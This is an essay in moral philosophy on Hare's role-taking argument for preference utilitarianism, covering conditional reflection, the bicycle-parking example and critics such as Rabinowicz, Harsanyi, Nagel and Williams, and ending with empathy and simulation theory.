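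Hare answered that he did not believe in a Cartesian self, a mental substance separate from the body, or in any self of the kind that Hume rejected. He still maintained that the other "I" is distinct from this one, because he cares whether this "I" suffers but may not care whether the other one does, and so accepts different prescriptions about the two. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks what rational basis this difference in concern has if there is no Cartesian self. Hare's answer also makes the principle of conditional reflection harder to defend. If my concern is what makes an imagined sufferer count as me, I cannot first establish that the sufferer would be me and then infer that I must be concerned.

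Vendler meant his suggestion to help Hare. The dentist wants to start drilling in the actual case, and wants the drilling to wait in an imaginary case where she is the patient. These preferences concern different situations, so she could satisfy both by drilling now. But if Vendler is right that there is only one situation, they conflict, and she has to weigh them against each other. Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view attractive but thinks it leaves Hare worse off. He understands the principle of conditional reflection as an expression of self-concern, the care for oneself that any well-integrated person has. Self-concern is directed at a definite person and extends to what might happen to that person in other circumstances. On Vendler's account, the dentist imagines someone else's life from the inside, so her concern for herself gives her no reason to adopt the preferences she finds there.

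Hare faces a problem either way. If the dentist imagines a situation in which she really is the patient, her self-concern may extend to it, but Hare must then explain, in the step from role-taking to utilitarianism, how a preference about that situation can oppose her preference about the real one. If she only changes her perspective on the real situation, she has no clear reason to treat the patient's preferences as her own. Coetzee similarly concludes that the motives Hare tells the decision-maker to regard as hers are not really hers, because we cannot make coherent sense of who the person in the reversed role is supposed to be.

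### Whether a person can know and not care

The principle is compatible with cruelty, because it concerns what a person wants to happen to *her* in the other's place. A dentist who knows exactly how much the drilling hurts might enjoy causing the pain and still dread being in the patient's place as much as he does. If Hare is right, her knowledge gives her a desire not to suffer in his place, which counts against drilling when she asks whether she ought to do it. But she can avoid that question by not thinking morally at all.

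A real counterexample would be someone who fully understands the patient's aversion but has no matching aversion to being in the patient's place herself. Hare denied that there could be such a person. In his replies to his critics, he gave the example of a whipping. Anyone can say that he would want the whipping to stop, but Hare thought that a person who has no present aversion to being whipped in that situation has not grasped what it would be like. This is persuasive about severe pain, because wanting the pain to stop is part of what it is like to be in agony. Someone who imagines the sensation without that desire has not imagined being in agony.

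The reply nevertheless comes close to making the principle true by definition. Suppose the indifferent dentist can predict every flinch and describe the pain so well that her patient agrees with every word. If Hare still says that she doesn't know what it would be like to be in his place, the only thing she lacks may be the preference itself. Hare can use "know" this way, but he also says that rational people have to take account of the relevant facts. That requirement is easy to accept because ignoring facts leads to mistakes, but it is harder to see why rationality should require "knowledge" that already includes wanting something.

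Rabinowicz objects that people do not endorse every preference they know they would have. If he were a sadist, he would want to cause pain. Knowing this does not make him now want himself to cause pain in that situation, because he regards the wish as corrupt. Similarly, many decent people suspect that in a burning theatre they would want to push others aside to reach the exit, but they now hope that someone would stop them.

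Hare could appeal to the qualification "other things being equal" and say that someone who imagines being a sadist acquires a preference for causing pain in the imaginary case, but also has a stronger preference against it. This is consistent, but the person's feelings and choices may give no evidence that he has acquired the first preference. *Moral Thinking* restricts which preferences a critical thinker should attend to, and Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses restrictions on irrational, imprudent and external ones. But a sadist can be well informed and careful of his own interests, so his preferences would not obviously be excluded as irrational or imprudent.

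Rabinowicz suggests that the principle may be better understood as a requirement of rationality than as a conceptual truth. It would then describe people who are ideally self-integrated and confident in their own preferences. He compares it with a principle about belief that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984. Under that principle, someone who knows what she would believe in a certain situation is committed to believing it now, conditionally on that situation's arising. If she violates the principle and gives the situation any chance of arising, a bookmaker can offer her bets that she will accept and that together lose her money whatever happens. In 1989 Rabinowicz suggested that a similar argument might show that violating the principle about preferences is irrational. But the bookmaker needs the imaginary situation to have some probability, and the probability that the dentist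 now occupies exactly her patient's position is zero, so the argument fails in just the cases that Hare's theory depends on.

On this weaker reading of the principle, the indifferent dentist could know all the facts. Her fault would be failing to integrate her present preferences with the ones she would have in the patient's place. Hare could try to show that this is a fault in reasoning, but he would need an argument that does not depend on the meaning of "know" or "I".

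Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different case in 1990. Socrates has decided to drink the hemlock because he thinks it the only virtuous course, and his friends desperately want him not to. He recognizes that in their place he would want what they want. Pettit and Smith think this need not move him, since he believes that in their place he would be blind to the virtue of the act. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies, following David McNaughton, that Socrates is bringing a moral conviction into critical thinking, where Hare allows only logic and non-moral facts. Socrates also decides what he ought to do before considering his friends' preferences, and Hare requires the opposite order. Both corrections are fair, but Rønnow-Rasmussen's reply also assumes, for the sake of argument, that representing his friends' wishes would give Socrates matching wishes, which is the claim Hare needs support for.

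The principle is most convincing for suffering, but Hare extends it to preferences of every kind. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of a person who dislikes opera and imagines what it is like to long to hear *Rigoletto*. According to Hare, he must now want *Rigoletto* played if he were that opera lover, and want it just as strongly. He may well agree, but perhaps only because he wants to enjoy himself in whatever position he occupies. Other preferences have no connection with enjoyment. A man may want his family to scatter his ashes at sea, although he will not be there to know whether they do it. I can understand his wish completely and still feel nothing like the pull of agony. If I don't want the ashes scattered at sea even for the case in which I am that man, it is hard to say what fact about him I have missed.

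### Where the term "role-taking" comes from

"Role-taking" as the name of a mental act comes from social psychology. Hare usually wrote of putting oneself in another's place, representing his situation to oneself and identifying with him. He used the word "role" for a position in a situation. For example, his archangel accepts a principle "no matter what role he himself were to occupy", and the two situations he distinguished in arguing against Vendler differ in who occupies which role.

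The American philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) used the phrase "taking the role of the other" in lectures that his students published as *Mind, Self, and Society* in 1934. He was explaining how a child comes to have a self. Small children play at being a parent or a shopkeeper, one part at a time. To play baseball, a child has to keep in mind what every other player expects and will do, and eventually he learns to see himself as the whole group sees him. For Mead, role-taking is a normal part of growing up and talking to other people, and it does not require moral thinking.

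Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who described moral development as a series of six stages, turned the idea into a method for making moral decisions, which he called "ideal role-taking" and set out in a 1973 article. A person imagines himself in each position in a situation and considers the claims he could make there. He then imagines that he doesn't know which of these people he is, asks whether he would still uphold each claim, and acts on the ones he would. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford what a druggist charges for the medicine that might save his dying wife. If the druggist imagined that he might be the wife, he could not keep putting his property rights before her life, but she could still uphold her claim to live if she imagined that she might be the druggist.

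Kohlberg considered Hare an ally. In a 1971 essay he treated universality and prescriptivity as marks of mature moral judgement, and placed Hare in a tradition that began with Kant. Philosophers writing about Hare also adopted the language of roles, including Silverstein in 1974. Coetzee has the decision-maker perform the role of each affected party in turn, and Rabinowicz writes of thought-experiments with role reversals. "Role-taking" is therefore the kind of term Hare's commentators use for something he described in other words.

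The term fits Hare's procedure in that a person considers every position, including the least comfortable one, before deciding what to prescribe. But Kohlberg's procedure tests claims, and a claim that fails the test, as the druggist's does, drops out. Hare's critical thinker collects preferences instead, and has to give the druggist's wish for money its full weight, however small that is compared with the weight of the wife's wish to live. Kohlberg also asks people to imagine that they do not know who they are. Rabinowicz notes that Hare wanted to keep this kind of pretence out of moral reasoning, and the dentist reasons knowing that she is the dentist.

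The psychologists' term "role-taking" also leaves out the step that matters most to Hare, which is acquiring the other person's preferences about what should happen to oneself in their place. A confidence trickster can take his victim's role very skilfully in Mead's sense by working out what she hopes for, what she fears and which lie she will believe. To take it in Hare's sense, he must also come to want, as strongly as she would, that nobody should swindle him if he were in her place.

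## From role-taking to preference utilitarianism

On Hare's account, someone who has put himself in the place of everyone his action affects forms a preference about what should happen to him in each position. These preferences will usually conflict, and he has not yet decided between them. In the sixth chapter of *Moral Thinking*, Hare argues that if the person still wants to say what *ought* to be done, he can only give the answer a preference utilitarian would give.

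### The steps of the argument

Hare did not number his premises, but his argument needs the following:

1. Universalizability: anyone who judges that he ought to do something to another person must make the same judgement about the case in which he is that person, with that person's preferences.
2. Prescriptivity: if he makes this judgement sincerely, he wants the thing done in both cases.
3. Conditional reflection: if he fully knows what the other person prefers, he has an equally strong preference about what should happen to himself in that person's place.
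4. Equal weight: when he chooses one prescription to cover all the cases, equally strong preferences count equally, whichever position they belong to.
5. Maximal satisfaction: he must choose the prescription that satisfies these preferences most when he adds them up.
6. So he ought to do whatever most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected.

Hare did not regard premises 4 and 5 as extra moral assumptions. He thought equal weight follows from universalizability, because the cases differ only in who occupies which position, and a universal prescription cannot mention individuals. He based the premise of maximal satisfaction on prudence. A sensible person whose own wishes conflict does what he wants most, all in all, and Hare thought role-taking turns a conflict between people into a conflict among one person's wishes.

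If the argument works, people who know all the facts and make no mistakes in reasoning can never disagree about what ought to be done. Sobel calls this the "archangelic agreement theorem" and notes that Hare later used it to explain how moral judgements can be objective. In *Sorting Out Ethics* (1997), a judgement is objective if any rational thinker who knows the non-moral facts must agree with it. Sobel finds this surprising in a philosopher who denied there are moral facts. Ross, who believed in moral facts, could allow that equally good men will sometimes reach opposite conclusions, whereas Hare could allow this only if one of them had made a mistake.

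### The car and the bicycle

In Hare's example, a driver wants to park where someone else has left a bicycle, and the owner would mildly prefer that he not move it. Hare gives no figures, so suppose that the driver's wish to park has a strength of 5 and the owner's wish that the bicycle stay there has a strength of 2.

The driver asks whether he ought to move the bicycle. He has to consider the case in which he is the owner, with the owner's aversion to its being moved. If he fully understands that aversion, he acquires a preference of strength 2 against anyone's moving the bicycle in that case. Hare then compares him with a man whose *own* bicycle is in the way. Moving it would be moderately inconvenient for this man and not parking would be highly inconvenient, so he naturally moves it. Hare sees no reason to treat the two-person case differently, since both preferences now belong to the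 driver.

G. F. Schueler in 1984 and Ingmar Persson in 1989 found a reason to treat the two cases differently. The man with his own bicycle has two wishes about the same situation and cannot satisfy both, but the other driver has one wish about the actual situation and another about an imaginary one in which he owns the bicycle. If he moves the bicycle, he gets what he wants in the actual situation and frustrates nothing he wants in the imaginary one. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem. It also arises with the dentist's two wishes about the drilling.

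When only two people are involved, universalizability supplies the missing conflict because the driver must find a single prescription for both cases. If he extends his wish to park to the case in which he is the owner, it outweighs the opposing preference of 2. If he extends the owner's preference to the actual case, his wish to park outweighs it. He can therefore prescribe moving the bicycle in both cases, as a preference utilitarian would recommend.

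### Three bicycles

Now suppose three people have left bicycles in the space, the driver would have to move all of them, and each owner objects with a strength of 2. The owners' preferences total 6, which outweighs the driver's 5, so a preference utilitarian says he ought to leave the bicycles alone. The driver has four cases to consider, and the table shows what happens when he extends his wish to park to each of them. Positive numbers favour moving the bicycles.

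| Position the driver imagines | Preference about that case | After he extends his wish to park |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | +5 | +5 |
| First owner | −2 | +5 − 2 = +3 |
| Second owner | −2 | +5 − 2 = +3 |
| Third owner | −2 | +5 − 2 = +3 |

The wish to park outweighs the other preference in every case because the driver weighs it against only one owner's preference at a time. He can prescribe moving the bicycles whatever position he occupies, and he would reach the same result if there were three hundred owners. He has satisfied universalizability, prescriptivity and conditional reflection. To reach the utilitarian answer, he must also weigh the three owners' combined preferences against his own, and none of those premises requires him to do so.

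Hare wrote that cases with many people "present less difficulty than at first appeared", because the conflicts in them also reduce to conflicts within one person. But the driver has one preference about each of four situations, not four preferences about one situation, so Hare needs a reason for adding these preferences together.

### Adding the preferences together

Persson suggested that the driver should pretend not to know which of the four cases is actual, treat them as equally probable, and choose the action with the best expected result. Moving the bicycles then has a one-in-four chance of satisfying a preference of 5 and a three-in-four chance of frustrating one of 2. Its expected value is 5/4 − 6/4, or −1/4, so he should leave them.

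Independently of Hare, the economist John Harsanyi had used the same device since 1953 to argue for utilitarianism. He held that a person makes a moral judgement about social arrangements when he asks which one he would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it. By the standard theory of rational choice under risk, that person will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, which is also the one with the highest total if the number of people is fixed.

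Harsanyi's argument works for many people as well as for two, because each extra person changes the probabilities. But it depends on the kind of pretence that Hare wanted to keep out of moral reasoning. Persson himself pointed out that his device makes people ignore some of the relevant information they have, whereas rationality requires them to use all of it. Rabinowicz's comment is "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that if the driver only pretends to accept a premise, he has no reason to accept the conclusion for real. In *Odwracanie ról* (2010), written in Polish, Rabinowicz also rejects Krzysztof Saja's suggestion that the thinker should suppose that the imaginary situations are real. In 1989, Hare gave Persson a different answer, which Rabinowicz finds quite unsatisfactory.

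In "What If I Were in His Shoes?" (1996), Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to do without any pretence. They noted that Hare identifies prescribing with preferring, so a driver who wants one prescription for all four cases needs to have the same preference about each. He starts with the preferences (+5, −2, −2, −2) and has to revise them until they are uniform, (x, x, x, x). People who have to revise their beliefs should change them as little as possible, and Rabinowicz and Strömberg applied this rule to preferences. If we measure the size of the change by ordinary Euclidean distance, the driver should choose the x that minimizes

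(5 − x)² + 3(−2 − x)².

The minimum is at x = −1/4, the average of the four preferences. The minimum is always at the average, and the average has the same sign as the sum, so the driver always reaches the utilitarian verdict.

Instead of using ordinary distance, the driver could measure the change by adding up the differences without squaring them, or by considering only the largest difference. The table gives the uniform preference that each measure produces, both in the original case and in one where the driver's wish to park has a strength of 7 and so outweighs the owners' 6.

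| Measure of change | Driver's wish is 5 | Driver's wish is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | −2, leave them | −2, leave them |
| Euclidean distance | −1/4, leave them | +1/4, move them |
| Largest difference only | +1½, move them | +2½, move them |
| *Utilitarian total* | *−1, leave them* | *+1, move them* |

Only Euclidean distance agrees with utilitarianism both times. The plain sum of differences makes the driver go with the majority however badly he wants to park, and the largest difference makes him ignore how many owners there are. The meaning of "ought" does not determine which measure he should use. Rabinowicz also cannot explain why Euclidean distance leads to the utilitarian conclusion. Squaring the differences gives extra weight to large ones, which looks like a concern for fairness between the people involved, and utilitarians have no such concern. He also doubts that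 people have the same reason to conserve their preferences as their beliefs. Someone who gives up a belief stops believing what he took to be true, and giving up a preference involves no comparable loss.

Rabinowicz now leans towards a suggestion from the philosopher Daniel Elstein, which stays closer to Hare. The driver extends all four preferences to all four cases at once, so that he has +5, −2, −2 and −2 about each of them. He now has conflicting preferences about every case, and when he weighs them he gets −1 every time. On this view, he first judges that he ought to move the bicycles insofar as he wants to park, and that he ought not to insofar as each owner objects. These partial judgements keep their weight even when others outweigh them. Hare had no place for such judgements, though the liar at the border needed one too. But Rabinowicz does not know what entitles the driver to turn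 each wish into a partial moral judgement before he reaches a verdict. Universalizability requires the verdict to be universal, but it does not obviously require anything of the wishes that go into it.

So each repair adds something to Hare's premises. Elstein's addition is the most natural, since many people think that everyone's wishes give them some reason to act. His addition is also close to what Hare was trying to prove.

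### Comparing strengths of preference

These calculations treat the driver's 5 and each owner's 2 as measurements on one scale. Economists can find out how strongly a person wants one thing relative to another from the gambles he would accept, but the unit of the resulting scale is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiplied all of one owner's numbers by three, he would make the same choices, but his 2 would become a 6, which alone would outweigh the driver's 5.

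Rabinowicz says that Hare more or less took it for granted that such comparisons are possible. Role-taking brings the preferences together in one mind. Once the driver has acquired the owner's preference at full strength, he can compare it with his wish to park just as he compares two wishes of his own. But to acquire it at full strength, he has to know how strong it is. If he imagines it as weaker than it is, he will acquire a weaker one, and comparing it carefully with his own will not reveal the mistake. He therefore needs some other way to compare the strengths of the two preferences, though role-taking can make him take account of the comparison.

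Harsanyi relied on imagination in a similar way. In his theory, an observer forms what economists call extended preferences, which rank combinations of an outcome and a person. She might prefer being the driver who has to park elsewhere to being the owner who finds his bicycle moved. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* calls this theory empathy-based, because the observer imagines acquiring each person's attributes, and considers it problematic. The observer has to make sense of being someone else, as Smith does when he tries to imagine being Napoleon. Two observers might also rank the combinations differently. Harsanyi thought that fully informed observers would agree, because the same causes would give any of them the same preferences. The philosopher John Broome objected in 1993 that this does not follow. A cyclist's upbringing might have made the driver care about bicycles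 as the cyclist does, but that doesn't settle whether he would now rather be the cyclist.

None of this shows that comparisons are impossible. Parents often know which of two children minds more about losing a turn, and nobody doubts that losing a leg matters more to one man than losing a parking space does to another. Hare could say that anyone who refuses to make such judgements will find it hard to treat people fairly on any theory. But a rough sense of who minds more is not enough in the case of the three bicycles, because the answer there depends on the difference between 5 and 6.

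Harsanyi's argument also raises a question about risk. Nagel remarks in the London Review of Books that maximizing expected satisfaction may not be the right choice even for one individual. A cautious person who might turn out to be anyone could prefer a society with lower average satisfaction if its worst position was less bad. Harsanyi answered that his figures come from people's choices between gambles and therefore already reflect their caution. But that makes it less clear that the figures measure how strongly people want things, as Hare needs them to.

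### Williams's World Agent

Suppose the driver has overcome all these difficulties and holds everyone's preferences at their true strengths. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams calls a thinker who has taken on the preferences of everyone in the world the World Agent, and argues that it could not deliberate as a person does. A person with conflicting wishes considers which of them he is ashamed of, which he could give up and what sort of life he wants, and judges them by his own values rather than simply acting on the strongest total. The World Agent has taken on the values of bigots and saints alike and has no standpoint from which to criticize any of them. Williams thought that a single person with such a collection of projects would be in a very bad state.

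Hare could answer that the critical thinker needs only to find a prescription he can accept for every position, which he can do without living as all these people. This is a good reply to the charge that the World Agent would go mad, but it does not explain why the thinker should settle conflicts between other people's values by adding up the strength of each, when a sensible person does not settle conflicts between his own values that way.

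John Rawls had made a related complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarians take a principle that makes sense for one person's choices and apply it to a whole society as if its members were a single person. Hare's two versions of the parking case illustrate Rawls's worry. A man who moves his own bicycle suffers the inconvenience and gets the parking space, but when he moves someone else's, the owner suffers the inconvenience and gets nothing. Hare's answer to this kind of complaint was that a person who gives everyone's interests the same weight as his own has not forgotten that they are different people. He is right, and utilitarians also know that the owner gets nothing in return. But Rawls's point was that this fact should affect the answer, and it has no effect once the driver has added up the preferences.

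### Nagel on impartiality

Nagel thought that the argument goes wrong before preferences are added together. He imagines a libertarian who believes that the state should not tax him to support poor single mothers, and a socialist who believes that it should. The libertarian also believes that it would be wrong to tax other people for his benefit if he were a poor single mother or her child. Both have universalized their judgements, and they use the same moral words with the same meanings, but they disagree about how much liberty and equality matter. Yet Hare's theory implies that one of them must have made a mistake about the facts or the logic, and that they could find out who was mistaken by discovering which system best satisfies people's preferences.

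According to Nagel, Hare has unwittingly brought a moral intuition into his account of moral language, namely Sidgwick's principle that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of another. Nagel calls this "a perfectly respectable intuition", but thinks that someone who rejects it is disagreeing with utilitarians about morality, not misusing the word "ought". He suggests that we could also reach universal prescriptions by asking what anyone in a given situation would have reason to do. The answer might be that everyone has reason to give some extra weight to his own concerns. A driver who accepts this can apply it to every driver and every owner, including himself in any of their positions.

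Hare can reply that such a driver still has to want the result in the case where he is the owner, and that knowing the owner's aversion gives him a preference against it. This reply has some force, because the driver cannot favour himself and ignore how that affects other people. But he may have considered those effects and still believe that people are entitled to put their own needs slightly ahead of a stranger's. Hare counts this belief as one more preference to be weighed against the owner's, and he treats the libertarian's belief about taxes the same way. In Hare's terms, someone who sticks to such a belief when the opposing preferences are stronger is a mild kind of fanatic.

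### The fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare imagined using forged evidence to convince a Nazi that the man and his wife are both of Jewish descent. Most Nazis would then be unable to accept their own principle. A few might say that they and their families should go to the camps too. Such a man puts an ideal above his own interests, including those he would have in other people's positions. In 1963, Hare could say that such people are rare, but he had no argument that they are mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first fully set out a tighter argument in a 1972 paper. He developed it in *Moral Thinking*.

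The new argument treats an ideal as a preference like any other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a creditor believes debtors who do not pay ought to go to prison, and that he holds this ideal with a strength of 20. A debtor dreads prison with a strength of 30. Under the 1963 argument, the creditor could have kept his prescription by accepting prison for himself. Under the 1981 argument, he must first fully represent the debtor's dread to himself, which gives him a preference of strength 30 against going to prison if he were in the debtor's position. His ideal is too weak to outweigh this preference, so he cannot sincerely prescribe prison for that case. He could if his ideal had a strength of 40, but then a preference utilitarian would also say that the debtor ought to go to prison.

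Hare therefore thought that fanatics could no longer escape his argument. The usual fanatic, whom he called impure, clings to a principle he learned and will not or cannot think critically about it. A pure fanatic would think critically, know everything about his victims' suffering, and still hold to his ideal. Hare held that this could happen only if the ideal was stronger than all the preferences against it, which he considered logically possible but did not think we should expect to meet. According to the Encyclopedia, a more likely fanatic shows, on this view, a kind of imprudence, since he does not give due weight to the interests he would have in other positions.

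But the creditor's ideal applies to all such debtors, including himself if he were one. So he has a preference of 20 for prison in the case where he is the creditor, and another of 20 for prison in the case where he is the debtor. If he adds up everything he now wants about both cases, he gets 40 in favour and 30 against, and the debtor goes to prison after all. A utilitarian counts the ideal once, because one person holds it, and gets 20 in favour and 30 against. To reach that result, Hare needs a rule that each preference counts only in the position of the person who has it. Conditional reflection does not supply this rule, because it gives the creditor the debtor's preference without removing any of his own.

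According to the Encyclopedia, Hare defends his position by arguing that someone who lets his own ideals override other people's stronger preferences is guilty of a kind of egoism. This would be a good answer to a creditor who wanted an exception for himself, but this creditor is willing to go to prison, and he thinks the ideal matters because it is correct, not because it is his. Hare can tell him that other people feel the same about their ideals, and that feeling more certain than they do doesn't settle the matter. That should make him doubt himself, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself if he still refuses to treat his ideal as just one person's wish.

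A different problem arises when many people share an ideal. If a million people each have a slight wish to see a small minority driven from the country, their combined wishes might outweigh the minority's desperate wish to stay. Hare could reply, as he did about slavery, that real cases are not like this, and he would very likely be right about any real persecution. But the majority's hostility still counts in favour of expulsion on his theory, and many people think it should count for nothing. Hare could also say that the hostility rests on false beliefs about the minority, and that critical thinkers should ignore preferences that depend on ignorance, but he would then have to say which preferences count.

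### Which preferences count

Hare described part of this question as "unfinished business" in *Moral Thinking*. It includes external preferences, which are about things that the person who has them may never experience. Suppose the driver moves the three bicycles and puts them back before two of the owners return. Those two wanted nobody to touch their bicycles, but they never find out. If their wishes still count, the total against him is 6 and he ought not to have moved the bicycles. If only frustrations that people notice count, the total is 2 and he did nothing wrong.

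Excluding external preferences would help with the hostile majority, or at least with members who never meet anyone from the minority. It would also bring Hare closer to the older utilitarians, who counted only pleasure or happiness. In *Odwracanie ról*, Rabinowicz attributes to Hare the view that only experiences matter, and that they can be as intense in a realistic dream as in waking life. Rabinowicz objects that this is Hare's personal opinion, which a general argument cannot assume. The view also fits badly with Hare's claim that his theory can respect people's wish not to be plugged into Smart's illusion machine.

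Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, considers treating genuinely external preferences as ill-formed. He suggests that this would be easier to accept if such preferences were very rare. For example, a man who seems to object to what homosexual couples do in private might really want to live in a certain kind of society, and vaguely believe that they threaten it. His preference would then be about his own experience and so be well-formed, but a critical thinker would have to count it.

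People also have preferences now about what should happen later, when they may want something else. Suppose a woman wants at twenty never to live in the suburbs, but at fifty she longs for a garden. Hare called her earlier wish a now-for-then preference and her later one a then-for-then preference. He dealt with such conflicts by requiring everyone to have an overriding preference now for maximizing the satisfaction of the wishes they have at each time about that time. Under this requirement, the woman's wish at twenty gives nobody a reason to keep her out of the suburbs at fifty. Hajdin remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. It also matters to the main argument, because Hare relied on prudence to explain why a person should maximize the satisfaction of the preferences he has collected. If prudence already includes an instruction to maximize, Hare has assumed the fifth premise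 rather than derived it. Excluding now-for-then preferences also excludes the wishes of the dead, such as Cheops's wish for a grand funeral, although most people think such wishes deserve some respect.

Uninformed preferences raise the question of whether the driver should keep his own knowledge when he imagines being the owner. Suppose the owner objects only because he thinks the driver will scratch the paint, and the driver knows he won't. If the driver keeps his knowledge, the objection disappears. Hajdin warns that if people may always do this, they will not be able to use critical thinking to decide how to treat those who are ignorant. The owner will still be upset when he comes back and sees that someone has moved his bicycle. But if the driver sets his knowledge aside, he has to give full weight to a preference based on a mistake. Rønnow-Rasmussen deals with irrational, imprudent and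 external preferences separately, and a thinker could have reason to exclude one kind and keep the others.

Fuller information can strengthen a preference as well as weaken it. Someone who has always been told that her comfort is unimportant may object very little when other people push her aside. If she had a better opinion of herself, she might object with a strength of 8, but she has learned to object with a strength of 1. Hare's argument requires a driver who takes her place to acquire the preference she actually has, so he will give her wishes exactly the weight they have for her and decide that he may push her aside too. To give her the preference she ought to have instead, he would already need a view about what people are worth, and he may not start with one in critical thinking.

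## What kind of empathy role-taking requires

Whether Hare's theory requires empathy depends on which of several abilities the word means. Hare's driver adopts the wish of the woman who has learned to object so little, at the strength it actually has. A friend of hers would probably mind on her behalf more than she does, so the driver seems to lack something the friend has, and many people would call it empathy. Others would say that he has perfect empathy, because he has understood her wish correctly and given it exactly the weight it has for her.

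### Understanding, sharing and caring

The title of Hare's chapter on role-taking, "Another's Sorrow", echoes a poem by William Blake. Blake asks, "Can I see another's woe, / And not be in sorrow too?" He then asks whether he can see another's grief and not try to relieve it. The first question is about affective empathy, coming to share another person's feeling, and the second is about sympathy, caring about another person's good. Affective empathy and sympathy both require cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks, feels or wants.

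A person can have one of these without the others. A dentist may see from a patient's grip on the armrest that he is terrified, and stay calm herself. She may catch his fear and want only to leave the room. Or she may want to spare him without sharing his fear, as parents do when they comfort a child who is afraid of the bath. In *The Nature of Sympathy*, the German philosopher Max Scheler separated true fellow-feeling from attitudes that only help us understand or reproduce others' experiences. He pointed out that a cruel man needs this kind of understanding to enjoy his victim's pain.

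Sympathy can also conflict with what the other person feels. Someone in a deep depression may believe that she does not matter. A friend who shares her feeling gets a sense of how worthless she seems to herself, but because he sympathizes with her, he also believes that she is worth looking after.

A dentist who has never minded needles will get the wrong answer about a patient who does if she only imagines herself in the chair. Hare's argument requires her to imagine being the patient, which is the most demanding of the kinds of imagining that C. C. W. Taylor distinguished.

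### What Hare asks for

Hare's theory always required what Coetzee calls "a certain power of imagination". The principle of conditional reflection, which Hare added in *Moral Thinking*, requires more. On Rønnow-Rasmussen's reading, representing another's situation includes wanting something, so it is not just a cognitive state.

Cognitive empathy is therefore necessary on Hare's account, but it is not enough. Sympathy is not necessary, and it differs from what Hare adds to cognitive empathy. A sympathetic dentist wants the patient to be spared pain, whereas Hare's principle gives her only a wish to be spared pain herself if she were in his position. Hare had good reason to leave sympathy out, because he wanted an argument that would persuade even the creditor who feels nothing for his debtor. An argument that assumed concern for the debtor would persuade only people who were already kind.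 Hare could still recommend sympathy as a habit at the intuitive level, since people who have it notice suffering that others overlook.

It is less clear whether Hare's theory requires affective empathy. In his 1988 replies to critics, he wrote that a person has not fully represented the situation unless they "feel the preference with the intensity" that the other person does. Taken literally, this means that the dentist must feel something as strong as her patient's dread before she can decide what she ought to do.

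The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hare had long distinguished pain from suffering. A person can be indifferent to a slight pain, or to any pain after a prefrontal lobotomy, but nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to stop. Hare therefore did not have to say that the dentist must be in pain. She has to come to want the suffering to stop in the case where she is the patient, and she can want this without having a toothache.

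Even so, it is hard to think clearly while feeling a want at full intensity. A hospital manager deciding the order of twenty operations would have to feel the fear and impatience of all twenty patients as strongly as they do. People in that state tend to try to escape it. An archangel could presumably still think clearly, but Hare wanted human beings to think critically some of the time, so he would do better to ask them to give each preference its proper weight, whatever they feel.

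### Preferences that nobody feels

Hare's remark about intensity also assumes that preferences have an intensity that can be felt, and many do not. Even while a father is absorbed in his work and not thinking of his children, he wants them to be safe. Philosophers call such a preference dispositional because it consists in how he would think, feel and act if the occasion arose. The Encyclopedia adds that even a currently active desire may show in what a person does without being felt. According to the Encyclopedia, Hare overlooks this when he writes of feeling preferences in general, although elsewhere he treats choice as evidence of what people prefer.

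Feeling can also mislead in the opposite direction. A sentimental man may be moved to tears by the thought of stray dogs and never give a penny to help them. His preference is strong if we measure it by how intensely he feels, but he hardly has one if we measure it by his conduct. LeBon finds a further ambiguity in Hare's use of "preference", which can mean a disposition to behave in certain ways or a rational judgement about what is valuable. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes but thinks he would be better off without them prefers to smoke in the first sense and to stop in the second.

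Hare could reply that strength has nothing to do with feeling. Rønnow-Rasmussen reads him as holding that a person's strongest preference is by definition the one that determines his choice. This works well when one person chooses between his own wishes, since his choice shows which is strongest. But it gives the dentist nothing to reproduce when she tries to represent her patient's wish, because his wish has never competed with hers in a single decision. She would have to work out what he would give up to satisfy it, and then give her own new preference equal power to determine her choice.

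She can then identify with him in two ways. She can imagine what it is like to be him, or she can adopt his prescriptions, which means wanting what he wants for the case in which she is him. The two ways coincide when he is in agony. With a dispositional preference, such as the father's, she can adopt the prescription but may find little to imagine. This matters because conditional reflection was most convincing about agony. If a preference has no felt quality, she cannot acquire it just by imagining more vividly, and Hare needs some other reason why knowing about the preference should lead her to acquire it.

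### Simulation and theory

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people work out what is going on in other minds. On one account, called the theory theory, people apply an everyday knowledge of psychology to each case, though they could not state most of what they know. They know, for example, that people who want something and see a way to get it usually try, and that people hate to fail narrowly.

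According to the rival account, simulation theory, people use their own minds to model other people's. Someone who wants to predict a friend's decision pretends to have her friend's beliefs and wishes, runs her own decision-making process on them, and attributes the result to the friend. She does not act on the result, so simulationists say the process runs "off-line". Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed versions of this account in 1986, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman became one of its main defenders.

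One of Goldman's examples comes from an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get caught in traffic and arrive thirty minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane is told that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96 percent of participants chose Mr Tees. Goldman doubted that so many people had a theory about the two men's annoyance, and thought it more likely that they had imagined missing each flight.

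Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied in 1992 with a case in which people predict badly. In a lottery experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who were handed one wanted $1.96. Few people who hear about the experiment expect this. Stich and Nichols argued that if people predicted by using their own minds to simulate the case, they should get it right, since they would be just as attached to a ticket they had chosen. Simulationists answered that reading a brief description does not give the mind the same input as picking a ticket. Most people in the field now think we use both methods, in proportions that vary with the task.

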